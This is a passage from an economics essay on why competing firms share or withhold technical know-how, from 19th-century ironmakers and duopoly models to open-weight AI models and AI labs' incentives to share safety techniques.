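Some firms appear to have shared technical information with everyone. *Collective invention* (Allen, 1983) examines ironmakers in England's Cleveland district between 1850 and 1875. They saved fuel by building furnaces with taller chimneys and blowing hotter air into them, and at least some of them reported their designs and results in print and at meetings of professional societies. Because anyone could use the figures, including people thinking of entering the industry, this was free revealing rather than know-how trading. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*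 (Nuvolari, 2001) describes the Cornish pumping engine as another case in which rivals freely released technical information.

Allen found the ironmakers' behaviour puzzling. If their reports sped up progress, the price of iron would fall, and so would the income of the firms that published them. Von Hippel suspected that the firms were trading know-how rather than giving it away. Published papers show what firms revealed but not what they held back, so the ironmakers may have printed only know-how that had lost its value and exchanged the rest in private. Cleveland is therefore weak evidence that rivals give valuable know-how to everyone, though on either reading the ironmakers were passing some of it to each other.

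### Ideas that build on each other

A steel engineer soon finds out whether a colleague's advice works by trying it, but judging an unfinished idea can take much longer. In Jeremy Stein's 2008 model of conversations between competitors, two rivals can exchange ideas honestly even if neither can detect a lie until the conversation is over.

Suppose Alder has an idea for cutting costs and can tell Birch. If it does, Birch has a chance *p* of thinking of another idea that builds on the first. Birch can then tell Alder, which has the same chance *p* of building on that idea in turn. The conversation ends when one of them has no new idea or keeps one back. The crucial assumption is that Birch can't reach the second idea without hearing the first.

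Each idea saves only a fraction β as much as the one before. If β is 0.9 and the first idea saves $20 per mower, the second saves $18 and the third $16.20. (The mower figures are again invented.) A mower costs $200 to make without any of the ideas, and buyers will pay up to $200. A fraction θ of each firm's customers would also consider the other firm's mower, which is identical. The rest buy from their usual firm and pay the full $200. The firms compete on price for the customers they share, so a firm profits from those customers only by the amount its costs are below its rival's. If both firms know the same ideas, neither profits from shared customers.

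Now suppose Alder has just thought of an idea that saves *s* per mower. By keeping it, Alder stays one idea ahead and earns an extra θ*s* per customer. By telling Birch, Alder gives this up in the hope of further ideas. The next one would save β*s* and arrives with probability *p*, so it is worth *pβs* on average. The one after that is worth (*pβ*)²*s*, and so on, and the whole series adds up to *s* × *pβ*/(1 − *pβ*). Alder benefits from these later savings only on the customers it has to itself, so it shares if

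(1 − θ) × *s* × *pβ*/(1 − *pβ*) ≥ θ*s*.

Cancelling *s* and multiplying both sides by (1 − *pβ*) gives (1 − θ)*pβ* ≥ θ(1 − *pβ*). The term θ*pβ* appears on both sides, and without it the condition is simply

*pβ* ≥ θ.

The condition is the same for every idea in the conversation, because the gain from keeping an idea and the gain from building on it shrink at the same rate.

With *p* = 0.6 and β = 0.9, the firms share if they have at most 54% of their customers in common. (The threshold for δ was also 0.54, by coincidence.) At 30% overlap, keeping the first idea earns Alder $6 per customer and sharing it earns about $16.40. At 60%, keeping it earns $12 and sharing it earns about $9.40. If every customer compares both mowers, Alder never shares, however inventive Birch is.

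Competing firms have a reason to be honest with each other when each idea builds on the last. If Alder passes on a false idea, Birch can't improve on it, and Alder immediately loses the improvement that Birch might have made. This holds even if the two firms will never meet again. But if Birch would think of its next idea whatever Alder said, Alder could pass on something useless, listen to everything Birch said and finish ahead. Birch would discover the lie only when it tried to use the idea, too late to punish Alder.

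The assumption is strong, and the blade trick and the deck press don't satisfy it. Their savings add up, but a firm can find either without knowing the other. Stein's model therefore gives Alder and Birch no reason to be honest about them, and they would have to rely on repeated dealing and catching cheats.

The model also predicts that the best ideas will stay in small groups, because an idea that has been improved several times is too valuable to offer to a newcomer, while a rough one may spread through the whole industry. Suppose Birch has finished talking to Alder and could now talk to a third firm, Cedar, and has 30% of its customers in common with each. To start the conversation, Birch has to reveal everything it has learned so far, in return for the same chance of a further improvement. With two ideas, it would give up $11.40 per customer for an expected gain of about $14.80, so it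 talks. With three, it would give up $16.26 for about $13.30, so it doesn't.

### The model in the laboratory

In *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*, Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019) had 100 students at the University of Texas at Dallas play a version of this game for money. The students acted as fund managers who swapped investment ideas while competing for investors. θ was 3/8 and β was 3/4. Each player's chance of a new idea was either 50% or 90%, and both players knew each other's chance. When both have a 50% chance, *pβ* equals θ, so sharing is only just worthwhile even if each is certain that the other will share. The students played 578 matches, each beginning with the first player holding an idea.

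| First player's chance of a new idea | Second player's chance | First players who shared the opening idea |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 50% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% |

The results follow the order the model predicts, though the difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The model also correctly predicts that the partner's chance of having something to give back made more difference than the player's own chance.

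The students also estimated how likely the other player was to share. When this estimate was ten percentage points higher, they were 5.6 points more likely to share themselves. When the other player's chance of having an idea was ten points higher, they were only 3.5 points more likely to share. The model predicts that the chance of an idea should matter more whenever it is lower than the expected willingness to share, but the experimenters found no sign of this. They concluded that a partner's reliability matters more to an exchange than their inventiveness. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the experimenters set the chances of an idea but not the students' beliefs, and students already inclined to share may expect the same of others.

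The players also shared more often than the payoffs justified. When both players had a 50% chance of a new idea, first players estimated on average a 56% chance that their partner would share. Under the model's formula, keeping the opening idea was the better choice at that probability, but 59% shared it. Some may have shared out of generosity or because they miscalculated, which companies with more money at stake may not do.

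### Different knowledge and different customers

Companies also exchange know-how through formal alliances. Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996), in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, used patent citations to measure the overlap between partners' technology before and after an alliance. Firms that had cited each other's patents before becoming partners tended to overlap more afterwards. This fits the idea that firms learn most easily from others with related knowledge, but it is limited evidence that rivals trade technology. Alliances usually rest on contracts, and a citation doesn't show that two firms compete for the same customers. Partners also have less to trade as their technology becomes more similar.

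*The Circulation of Ideas in Firms and Markets* (Hellmann and Perotti, 2011) argues that having something to offer matters even for half-finished ideas that only someone with the right skills can complete. In the model, a person without ideas may steal an inventor's idea, but when two people with ideas meet, neither ends up worse off. The inventors are not established firms selling to the same buyers, however, so the model leaves out Alder's main reason for keeping quiet.

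The case for trade and the case for withholding thus rest on different assumptions about how much rivals can learn from each other and how many customers they share. Both factors favored trade among the early minimills. They used much the same equipment, so one mill's solution was likely to work in another, and transport costs kept most of them in separate regional markets. By the 1980s many were competing directly, but they kept trading know-how they didn't consider vital.

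## How well these models fit software and AI models

Unlike steel, software costs almost nothing to transport, so two firms with similar programs usually compete for the same customers everywhere. In Stein's model of conversations between competitors, that overlap gives firms a reason not to share ideas. Yet rival companies jointly maintain Linux, the free operating system, and publish many of their improvements to it. The duopoly models make assumptions about what an advance does, how well a firm can hide it and how the firm earns money. Several of these assumptions are wrong for software, but they fit AI labs that sell access to their AI models better.

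### Better products instead of cheaper ones

The blade trick made each mower cheaper to build. One more copy of a program already costs almost nothing, so most advances in software make the program better instead. The profit formula still holds for these improvements if firms compete on quantity. Suppose a smoother cut makes every buyer willing to pay $20 more for an Alder mower. At any given output, Alder's margin rises by $20, just as it would if the mower cost $20 less to make. In this case *x* is the added value, and Alder still loses by giving the improvement away.

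A bigger difficulty is that software firms may not compete on quantity. A software firm can serve the whole market without building a factory, so it is closer to price competition. Under price competition, buyers of identical products get the entire benefit of a swap. AI labs are more like mower makers, because every answer from a model uses time on expensive chips, and labs must order chips and data centres long before they know how many customers they will have. A way of running the same model on fewer chips lowers the cost of each answer, much as the blade trick lowers the cost of each mower.

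### How firms keep the gain

The blade trick is hard to sell to a rival who hasn't seen it. This is an example of a general problem with information that Kenneth Arrow described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow also doubted that any law could make information fully ownable, because using it reveals part of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

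David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that when an advance is easy to copy, the profits often go to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as the factories, sales staff or repair service that the new product needs. EMI, a British electronics and music company, introduced the CT scanner but lost the market to firms such as General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment.

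Surveys of research managers support both men. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 executives in 130 lines of manufacturing to rate ways of protecting an advance on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of protecting an advance | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to stop copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
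| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Gaining production experience faster | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Patents worked best for drugs, probably because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are the same. Computer makers rated patents only 3.3 for processes and 3.4 for products. Secrecy protected processes better than products, since a firm can hide what happens inside its factory but has to advertise and sell its products.

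Eleven years after that survey went out, managers ranked secrecy higher. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 US manufacturing labs. Managers said that secrecy and lead time had each effectively protected just over half of their new products, while patents came last. The two surveys had 33 industries in common. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in 24 of them in the later survey, up from none in the earlier one. The surveys used different scales, so only the rankings are comparable, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change. However, Japanese managers who answered the same questions rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods.

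Both surveys covered only manufacturers. Levin and colleagues also suspected that their survey included too few start-ups, for which patents might work relatively well. That doesn't seem to be true of software start-ups. In *High Technology Entrepreneurs and the Patent System* (2009), Graham, Merges and colleagues reported that software start-ups ranked being first to market as the most important of seven ways to protect an advance, and patents as the least important.

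Secrecy also fails if a rival makes the same discovery for itself, as *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) points out. This is a particular risk for equal rivals working on the same problems. Von Hippel's lecture in *Users often freely reveal their innovations* includes data on people who answered technical questions about Apache, a free program that runs websites. Among them, 61% of occasional helpers and 38% of frequent helpers thought that many other people knew the answer they had given.

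Von Hippel concludes that a firm's choice is often between revealing an advance now and waiting until others have it anyway. In the mower example, giving Birch the blade trick costs Alder about $48,900 a year. If Birch would have found the trick within four months, giving it away costs Alder only about $16,300, and a fairly small benefit from publishing would make up for that.

### Why software firms give code away

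One such benefit comes from selling a related product. A company that makes only grass bags would lose nothing by publishing the blade trick, because cheaper mowers would lead to more sales of mowers and bags. Similarly, a chip maker that improves Linux makes its chips more useful. Alder makes both mowers and bags, so it would have to weigh extra bag sales against strengthening a rival. Firms can also gain as buyers, as Alder might from cheaper bearings. Von Hippel cites IBM, which revealed its method of wiring chips with copper and stood to pay less for the equipment once other firms used the method too.

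Companies rarely share everything, however. Joachim Henkel's *Selective Revealing in Open Innovation Processes* (2006) found that firms that build Linux into devices revealed, on average, about half of the code they had written for it. When a firm distributes a modified version of Linux, the licence requires it to give recipients the source code, the human-readable form of the program. The firm can therefore keep its changes secret until its product is on sale. Firms thus withhold the code that sets their product apart while that code is most valuable, and share code that others may fix and improve.

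#### Network effects

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful as more people use it. A word processor is worth more when colleagues can open its files. Buccella, Fanti and Gori (2023), in *Optimal R&D disclosure in network industries*, add this effect to a duopoly in which firms choose quantities. If buyers correctly foresee how much each firm will sell, the price of firm *i*'s product is

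pᵢ = 1 − qᵢ − qⱼ + n(qᵢ + kqⱼ).

Here *n* is the strength of the network effect. The compatibility of the two products, *k*, runs from 0 (users of one gain nothing from users of the other) to 1 (all users belong to one network).

In one numerical example with no network effect, the firms' profits are highest when 98% of each firm's research reaches the other, while total welfare, which includes the benefit to buyers, is highest at 78%. With a network effect of *n* = 0.5 and fully compatible products, both are highest at 100%. If the products are incompatible, profits are highest at 85% and welfare at 67%. Network effects therefore favour openness only when the rival's users also make the firm's own product more valuable.

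This does not explain why a firm would share on its own initiative. The model assumes that both firms share at the same rate, and under that condition both would want nearly full sharing even without a network effect. The prisoner's dilemma arises because each firm decides for itself. In the equations of Buccella and colleagues, a firm's own cost saving raises its output in proportion to 2 − *n*, while a saving that only its rival enjoys lowers it in proportion to 1 − *nk*. Since *n* is below 1 and *k* is at most 1, a saving that only the rival enjoys always lowers the firm's output. For example, using the mower figures in these equations with *n* = 0.5 and full compatibility, a one-way gift of the blade trick costs Alder 16% of its profit, compared with 31% without a network effect. Alder loses less with the network effect, but it would still need some other benefit to make the gift worthwhile.

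#### Advances that build on each other

Software developers build on earlier programs. In *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation* (2009), Bessen and Maskin model industries like this, where each advance makes the next one possible and firms try different approaches to finding it. A firm that copies an advance takes some of the innovator's profit, but it can then also look for the next advance. If each firm has an independent 50% chance of finding it, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two firms will, and the original innovator can copy the result if its rival succeeds. An innovator can therefore be better off if its rivals copy it.

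Levin and colleagues offer the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s as an example of rapid progress that strong protection of inventions might have prevented. Chip makers widely licensed their patents to each other because each needed many of the others' inventions. But established firms rarely licensed to a newcomer until it had gained a significant position in the market. This supports the view that firms trade technology with their equals, though these firms, unlike Alder and Birch, had contracts and the threat of lawsuits.

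#### Sharing as a coordination game

Open-source licences can also make it safer to share first. *Private-Collective Innovation and the Fragility of Knowledge Sharing*, a University of Nottingham discussion paper by Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger (2006), models two innovators who decide in turn whether to share or conceal their knowledge. The follower sees the leader's choice before making its own. Each gains from receiving the other's knowledge. An innovator that receives knowledge and conceals its own may earn an extra payoff, for example by combining both sets of code in a program it sells.

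If sharing costs nothing and the follower can't earn the extra payoff, the game has two equilibria, one where both players share and one where both conceal. The paper therefore calls it a coordination game, in which the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other. A licence that forbids selling closed versions of the code can create this situation by removing the extra payoff. But the equilibrium with sharing is weak. If neither player can earn the extra payoff, each earns the same whether it shares or conceals, given the other's choice, so even a small cost of sharing turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

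Gächter and colleagues tested this with 228 students in St. Gallen and Zurich, who played for money. When neither player could earn extra by concealing, 84% of leaders shared. If the leader shared and the follower had nothing to gain by concealing, about 73% of followers shared too. That fell to fewer than 30% when concealing earned the follower an extra 10 points on top of the 30 it already had, and to between 10% and 14% when it earned an extra 30. The follower's extra payoff mattered more than the leader's. Raising the follower's from 0 to 10 points cut the chance that both would share by 46 percentage points, while the same increase for the leader cut it by 20.

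The game assumes that the giver loses nothing when the other player improves, so it fits firms that use a program better than firms that sell it. It also fits Linux better than most AI models with published weights. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.) The usual licences for these models let a company improve a model and sell the result without publishing its improvements, so the follower is still tempted to keep them private.

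### What a lab can hide, and what gets out

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can keep private both the weights and the training recipe (the data, methods and settings used to produce them). This lets it sell access to the model while hiding the model almost as a factory hides a process. The manufacturing surveys' scores for processes may therefore be a better guide to how well secrecy works for AI than their scores for products.

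Some knowledge still reaches competitors when researchers change labs. What they remember about failed experiments can save a new employer months of work. California, where several leading labs are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Methods also spread through published papers, including those by a lab's academic partners.

The third route is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Leading labs forbid customers to build competing models this way and have begun to defend against it together. But customers have to see the answers they buy, so a lab can make distillation harder but can't rule it out. A model trained this way may gain the stronger model's skill at mathematics, for example, without its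 developer learning how the stronger model acquired that skill.

The cost of copying also depends on what gets out. A rival that gets the weights has a finished model, while one that gets only the recipe still has to gather data and pay for a training run, which can be very expensive at the frontier. A published recipe therefore helps a small company less than it helps a rival that already has the chips to use it.

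The lag between private models and those with published weights roughly measures how long an advantage lasts. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

These figures suggest that an advantage is short, but they don't explain why. The followers could have learned from former employees, papers or the leader's outputs, or found the same methods themselves. A steady gap doesn't prove that anything leaks, either. Like the second car in Kokotajlo's example, a follower can stay the same number of months behind even if every firm hoards everything. The measurements may also understate the gap, because the leader may use a model privately for months before releasing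 it, and a follower may train its model to do well on the tests.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 show how hard it is to separate the causes. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released R1, which reasons in a similar way, and published its weights and a description of its training. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Even if they are right, o1 may have helped them by showing that the approach worked. Angenendt and Ganglmair found that announcing a success carries this risk when a rival's research is similar.

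### Does position in the race explain who publishes?

AI developers' choices in 2026 broadly fit the mower example, in which a firm that was behind lost less by giving its advance away than one that was ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, while several Chinese developers behind them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish theirs.

Another model, from Anton and Yao's *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information* (2003), predicts much the same pattern. A firm has invented a new product, and only the firm knows its production cost. It chooses how much of its method to describe in a patent. If a court later strikes the patent down, a rival may use whatever the patent disclosed. A fuller description helps the rival but also has the signaling effect that Jansen described.

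In this model, more capable firms disclose more, but only less capable firms ever disclose everything they know. A strong firm can prove that it is ahead while still holding a good deal back. A weak firm risks little by disclosing everything if its rival probably already has a method as good. Applied to AI, this would mean that a follower can publish its whole method at little risk, while a leader publishes just enough to impress people. The model fits AI labs only loosely, since they rely on secrecy much more than on patents.

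Labs reveal what their models can do more readily than how they built them. They publish test scores at release because customers want to compare products, and a score gives rivals little to copy. Announcing what an unreleased model can do brings in no sales yet and may show rivals which research is worth trying. A lab might still announce it to attract investors and recruits, but test scores at release are a poor guide to what its unreleased models can do.

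A lab's position in the race does not explain why labs that stayed ahead became more secretive about training. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing competition and safety. OpenAI was a leader both times, but by 2023 it was selling a very popular product. Google published the design of the transformer, which is now standard, in 2017. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world — until ChatGPT caught up* (2023), the Washington Post reported that Google had told its researchers to share papers only after it had turned the work into products. This fits Erkal and Minehart's result that sharing tends to stop as firms get close to the market. OpenAI's safety reason could also be genuine, but an outsider can't tell how much it influenced the decision.

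A company's position in the race also doesn't explain why it publishes some of its models and not others. Google and OpenAI have both published the weights of smaller models while keeping their best ones private. Alibaba, which publishes many of its Qwen models, kept the weights of its large Qwen3-Max private. xAI released the weights of older Grok models while selling access to newer ones. These companies held different positions, but all withheld the models that would have lost the most value if published. Von Hippel's comparison between the value of using know-how and the extra value of keeping it from others explains this better than a ranking of companies does.

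A company's business model also affects whether it shares its AI models. When Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 why Meta published the weights of its Llama models, he noted that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to them. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a popular free model can bring in customers who need servers to run it. Chinese developers may also publish because they lack the chips to serve everyone themselves, or because foreign companies are reluctant to send data to servers in China. Most of these companies are also behind the leaders, so simply comparing leaders with followers can't separate the effect of a company's position from that of its business model.

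DeepSeek is the hardest company to explain with the withholding models, because it sells access to its AI models and still publishes the weights of its strongest ones. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection when technology changes this fast, and that publishing helps attract talented people. If he is right about secrecy, DeepSeek gives up a few months of advantage each time it publishes, and gains recruits and a reputation that may last longer than the advantage would have.

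## The case that AI labs will share safety techniques

Labs may give away safety techniques while keeping the rest of their know-how secret, because each lab is also harmed by the others' accidents. Suppose Alder and Birch now train AI models instead of making mowers, and Alder has a technique that would make Birch's model less likely to help criminals shut down a hospital chain. If the technique wins Alder few customers, Alder may be better off giving it to Birch for free.

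### When a gift pays for itself

Alder has to weigh the profit it would lose to Birch against the protection it would get. It gains from the gift if

(fall in the probability of an accident at Birch) × (Alder's loss from that accident) > (profit Alder loses to Birch).

Suppose, for illustration, that an accident at Birch would cost Alder $20 billion and that the technique cuts the probability of an accident from 3% to 2%. That reduction is worth $200 million to Alder, so Alder gains by sharing the technique as long as it loses less than that to Birch as a result.

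A lab that meets this condition doesn't need a contract or the prospect of later favours to make sharing worthwhile, as Alder did with its blade trick, so it can share even with a lab that has nothing to teach it. It may also gain by publishing. If five rivals adopt the technique and each becomes one percentage point less likely to have such an accident, Alder gains about $1 billion.

The answer changes if the technique also improves the product. A better way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also stop it from refusing harmless ones, which customers notice at once. Suppose Birch would use this improvement to take $500 million of profit from Alder. The protection is still worth only $200 million, so Alder keeps the technique. Alder would share only if the technique cut the probability of an accident by more than 2.5 percentage points, or if the accident would cost Alder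 more than $50 billion.

Alder's loss from an accident at Birch may also be smaller than it looks, because some of Birch's customers will move to Alder. If the public blames Birch alone, Alder may even profit. The condition also leaves out harm to anyone else. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that a company can't pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst catastrophes. They add that the people who run and work for AI companies also care about not harming others, which should make them more careful than profit alone would.

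The argument that safety techniques win few customers is that buyers can't easily judge safety. A buyer can learn in an afternoon which of two models writes better code, but serious accidents are too rare to show which is safer. Askell and colleagues expect customers to find complex models as hard to judge as aviation software. A lab therefore loses less by sharing a technique, but it also has less reason to develop one, since customers won't pay for safety they can't see. A lab that manages to sell itself as the safe choice has more to lose by sharing.

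Finally, Birch has to use the technique to become safer, and not to save money elsewhere or release a riskier model sooner.

### Models of firms that share security information

Economists have studied a similar decision in computer security. From 1998 the US government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which firms tell each other about attacks and defences. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms in such a group. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and passes on a fraction of what it learns. Its chance of a breach depends on its own spending and on what the other firm passes on. Each firm tries to minimise its spending plus its expected loss from a breach.

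In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million on their own, and an enforced agreement makes each share half of what it learns. Each then spends $6.67 million and gets the equivalent of $3.33 million from the other, so both are exactly as safe as they would be without the agreement, at two thirds of the cost.

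This weakens the argument that sharing protects the giver. If Birch responds to Alder's technique by cutting its own safety work until its risk is back where it was, the probability does not fall and Alder gains no protection. The results differ in other versions of the model. In one example, breaches become less likely because the cut in the firm's own spending only partly offsets what it learns from its partner. In another, the probability of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the firm cuts its spending by more than the shared knowledge makes up for. Alder should therefore prefer to share techniques that do something Birch's safety team could not have done itself.

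Gordon and colleagues predict that the firms will share nothing if they can choose how much to share. When Alder passes on more, Birch spends less on security and so has less to pass back, which raises Alder's costs. Nothing offsets this, because the model assumes that a breach at Birch costs Alder nothing. The proposed remedy is to charge each firm for the other's losses and pay it a fixed subsidy so that the charges balance out on average. Each firm then minimises the two firms' combined costs, and sharing everything becomes worthwhile.

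A shared accident cost partly achieves this without anyone having to collect a charge. If an accident costs Birch $100 billion and Alder $20 billion, Alder already loses a fifth as much as Birch. That gives Alder a reason to share safety techniques that the firms in the model lack. But Alder still ignores most of Birch's loss when it decides how much to spend on safety research, so labs could share readily and still do too little of that research. This is a form of free-riding, in which each firm relies on the other's work and cuts back on its own.

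Early experience with the ISACs was discouraging. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* attributes such silence to firms' fears of breaking privacy or antitrust law, losing sales or seeing their share price fall, and helping competitors who contribute nothing. However, the survey question was about whom a company notifies after an incident, so the answers are weak evidence of whether firms share defensive techniques.

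#### When sharing softens price competition

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, find that competing firms may share security information voluntarily. In their model, two firms with competing products decide how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares may lose customers because news of its breaches can leak. Its rival gains customers because they trust a company more when it can learn from a competitor's mistakes. The rival raises its price as demand grows, which allows the firm that shared to raise its own.

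How much this helps depends on how closely the products compete. If a rival's price affects a firm's sales almost as much as the firm's own price does, the equations imply that sharing is profitable when the rival's demand rises by more than about twice as much as the firm's own demand falls. If the rival's price matters half as much, the rise must be more than four times the fall. If the products don't compete at all, the firm gains nothing from the rival's success. Closer competitors therefore share more, the opposite of what the duopoly models predict for a cost-saving trick like the blade.

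The result depends on an assumption that Gal-Or and Ghose do not measure, which is that sharing makes customers trust the rival more. If sharing makes customers trust the rival less, they find that neither firm shares anything. It is hard to guess how strong this effect would be for AI. A bank choosing a model, for example, may never learn that one lab borrowed a safety technique from another.

In the model, firms also have a reason to withhold some techniques. When the cost of security rises with sales, sharing a technique lowers the rival's cost of serving each customer, and the rival may cut its price. This applies to some AI safety techniques. A lab that checks every answer for dangerous content uses chip time on each check, so giving a rival a cheaper check is much like giving it the blade trick. Even when firms do share, each ignores some of the benefit to others, so they share less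 than would maximise their joint profits. The amount that would be best for firms and customers together is higher still.

### Nuclear plants, airlines and chemical companies

In other industries, an accident at one company has hurt the others. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and shut off emergency cooling, but they found the fault after about twenty minutes and the reactor was unharmed. Another company ran a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and its operators did not learn of the mistake. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there too. The operators made much the same mistake, took more than two hours to find the valve, and part of the core melted.

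The accident also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong, because the federal regulator stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year and ordered costly changes at plants across the country. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) uses the industry's response as an example of cooperation after a shared loss. The operators created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. It also circulates reports of faults and near misses, so that operators in Pennsylvania can learn about a stuck valve at a plant in Ohio.

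INPO could pressure a bad operator in several ways. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other operators, graded each plant, and chief executives learned how their own plants compared. The industry's mutual insurer took the grades into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down, reinforced this pressure. Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO's agreement with this regulator may explain why people generally consider INPO more successful than other self-regulation schemes.

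Emergency shutdowns at US reactors fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably caused some of this drop, but the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much. The comparison with AI labs is also limited because most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies with regulated prices, and a utility in Ohio lost no customers when it helped one in Pennsylvania. INPO is therefore evidence that firms will share when an accident would hurt them all and sharing costs almost nothing, but it can't show whether they would share at the expense of profit.

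Airlines are a better test because they compete for the same passengers. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, the US space agency, which removes the names and issues warnings to the whole industry. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, normally doesn't punish a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involves an accident or a crime. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled flight data and staff reports through an independent non-profit. An airline can compare itself with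 the industry average but can't see a particular rival's data.

These schemes depend more on protecting those who report than on punishing those who don't. The risk of being killed on a US airline flight fell by roughly four fifths in the decade to 2008. Sharing helped the industry decide which hazards to fix first, but much of the fall came from equipment that the regulator made compulsory, such as cockpit alarms that warn of high ground. OpenAI notes that the whole airline sector benefits commercially because governments investigate every incident. Airlines are thus good evidence that direct competitors will share warnings when they have confidentiality and a strong regulator, but weaker evidence that they will give away techniques they have paid to develop.

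The chemical industry also had a disaster that damaged every company's reputation, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. A few years later the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, which required members to follow common codes on safety and pollution and encouraged them to share good practice. In its early years the programme had no independent inspections and no real penalty for members who ignored the codes.

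In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of Responsible Care members with those of other chemical companies. They found no sign that the programme made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more were also more likely to join. A member could free-ride on the programme's reputation whatever it did at its own plants. Emissions are only part of what Responsible Care covered, and the study does not show whether members shared less know-how than they would have without the programme.

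Chemical companies thus joined a common programme because they shared the cost of accidents, but this apparently wasn't enough to make them do expensive work that nobody checked. INPO had inspectors and the backing of a regulator. AI labs compete directly, as airlines do, but the Frontier Model Forum has no power to inspect its members' safety work, so a lab can learn a technique from another lab without ever spending the money to apply it properly.

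### How much trust cooperation needs

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, ask when AI companies will develop their systems carefully although each could move faster by cutting corners. In their paper a company "cooperates" if it does enough work on safety, whether or not it shares that work. Suppose Alder thinks that Birch will cooperate with probability *p*. Alder should cooperate too if

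p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Alder gets *a* if both labs are careful, *b* if only Alder is, *c* if only Birch is, and *d* if neither is.

Five changes make cooperation more likely. Greater trust between labs raises *p*. A larger benefit when all labs are careful raises *a*, and better protection for a lab that is careful alone raises *b*. A smaller gain from cutting corners against a careful rival lowers *c*, and a worse outcome when all labs are careless lowers *d*.

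With invented payoffs of *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4, Alder should be careful if it thinks Birch is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If new evidence shows that a careless industry would do more damage to both labs, *d* might fall to 3, and the threshold would drop to about 33%. If *d* stays at 4 but *c* rises to 9, the threshold is about 67%. If *c* rises above 10, Alder is back in a prisoner's dilemma and does better by cutting corners, however likely Birch is to be careful.

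Close rivals are likely to have a high *c*, because a few weeks saved on testing may decide which lab releases first. Askell and colleagues therefore expect cooperation on safety to be hardest between labs that are nearly level. In know-how trading, by contrast, a firm most wants partners that know as much as it does. Askell and colleagues stress that their analysis assumes an advantage to being first, which may not exist in AI, and that repeated dealings make cooperation easier than in their one-round table.

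Sharing a technique can itself make cooperation more likely. OpenAI notes in its summary of the paper that companies will be less tempted to skip safety precautions if the precautions are cheap and easy to apply. If Alder gives Birch a test that takes a day instead of a month, Birch saves much less time by skipping it. Alder can then be more confident that Birch will run the test, and has less reason to skip its own.

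### Paying a rival to give up a dangerous technology

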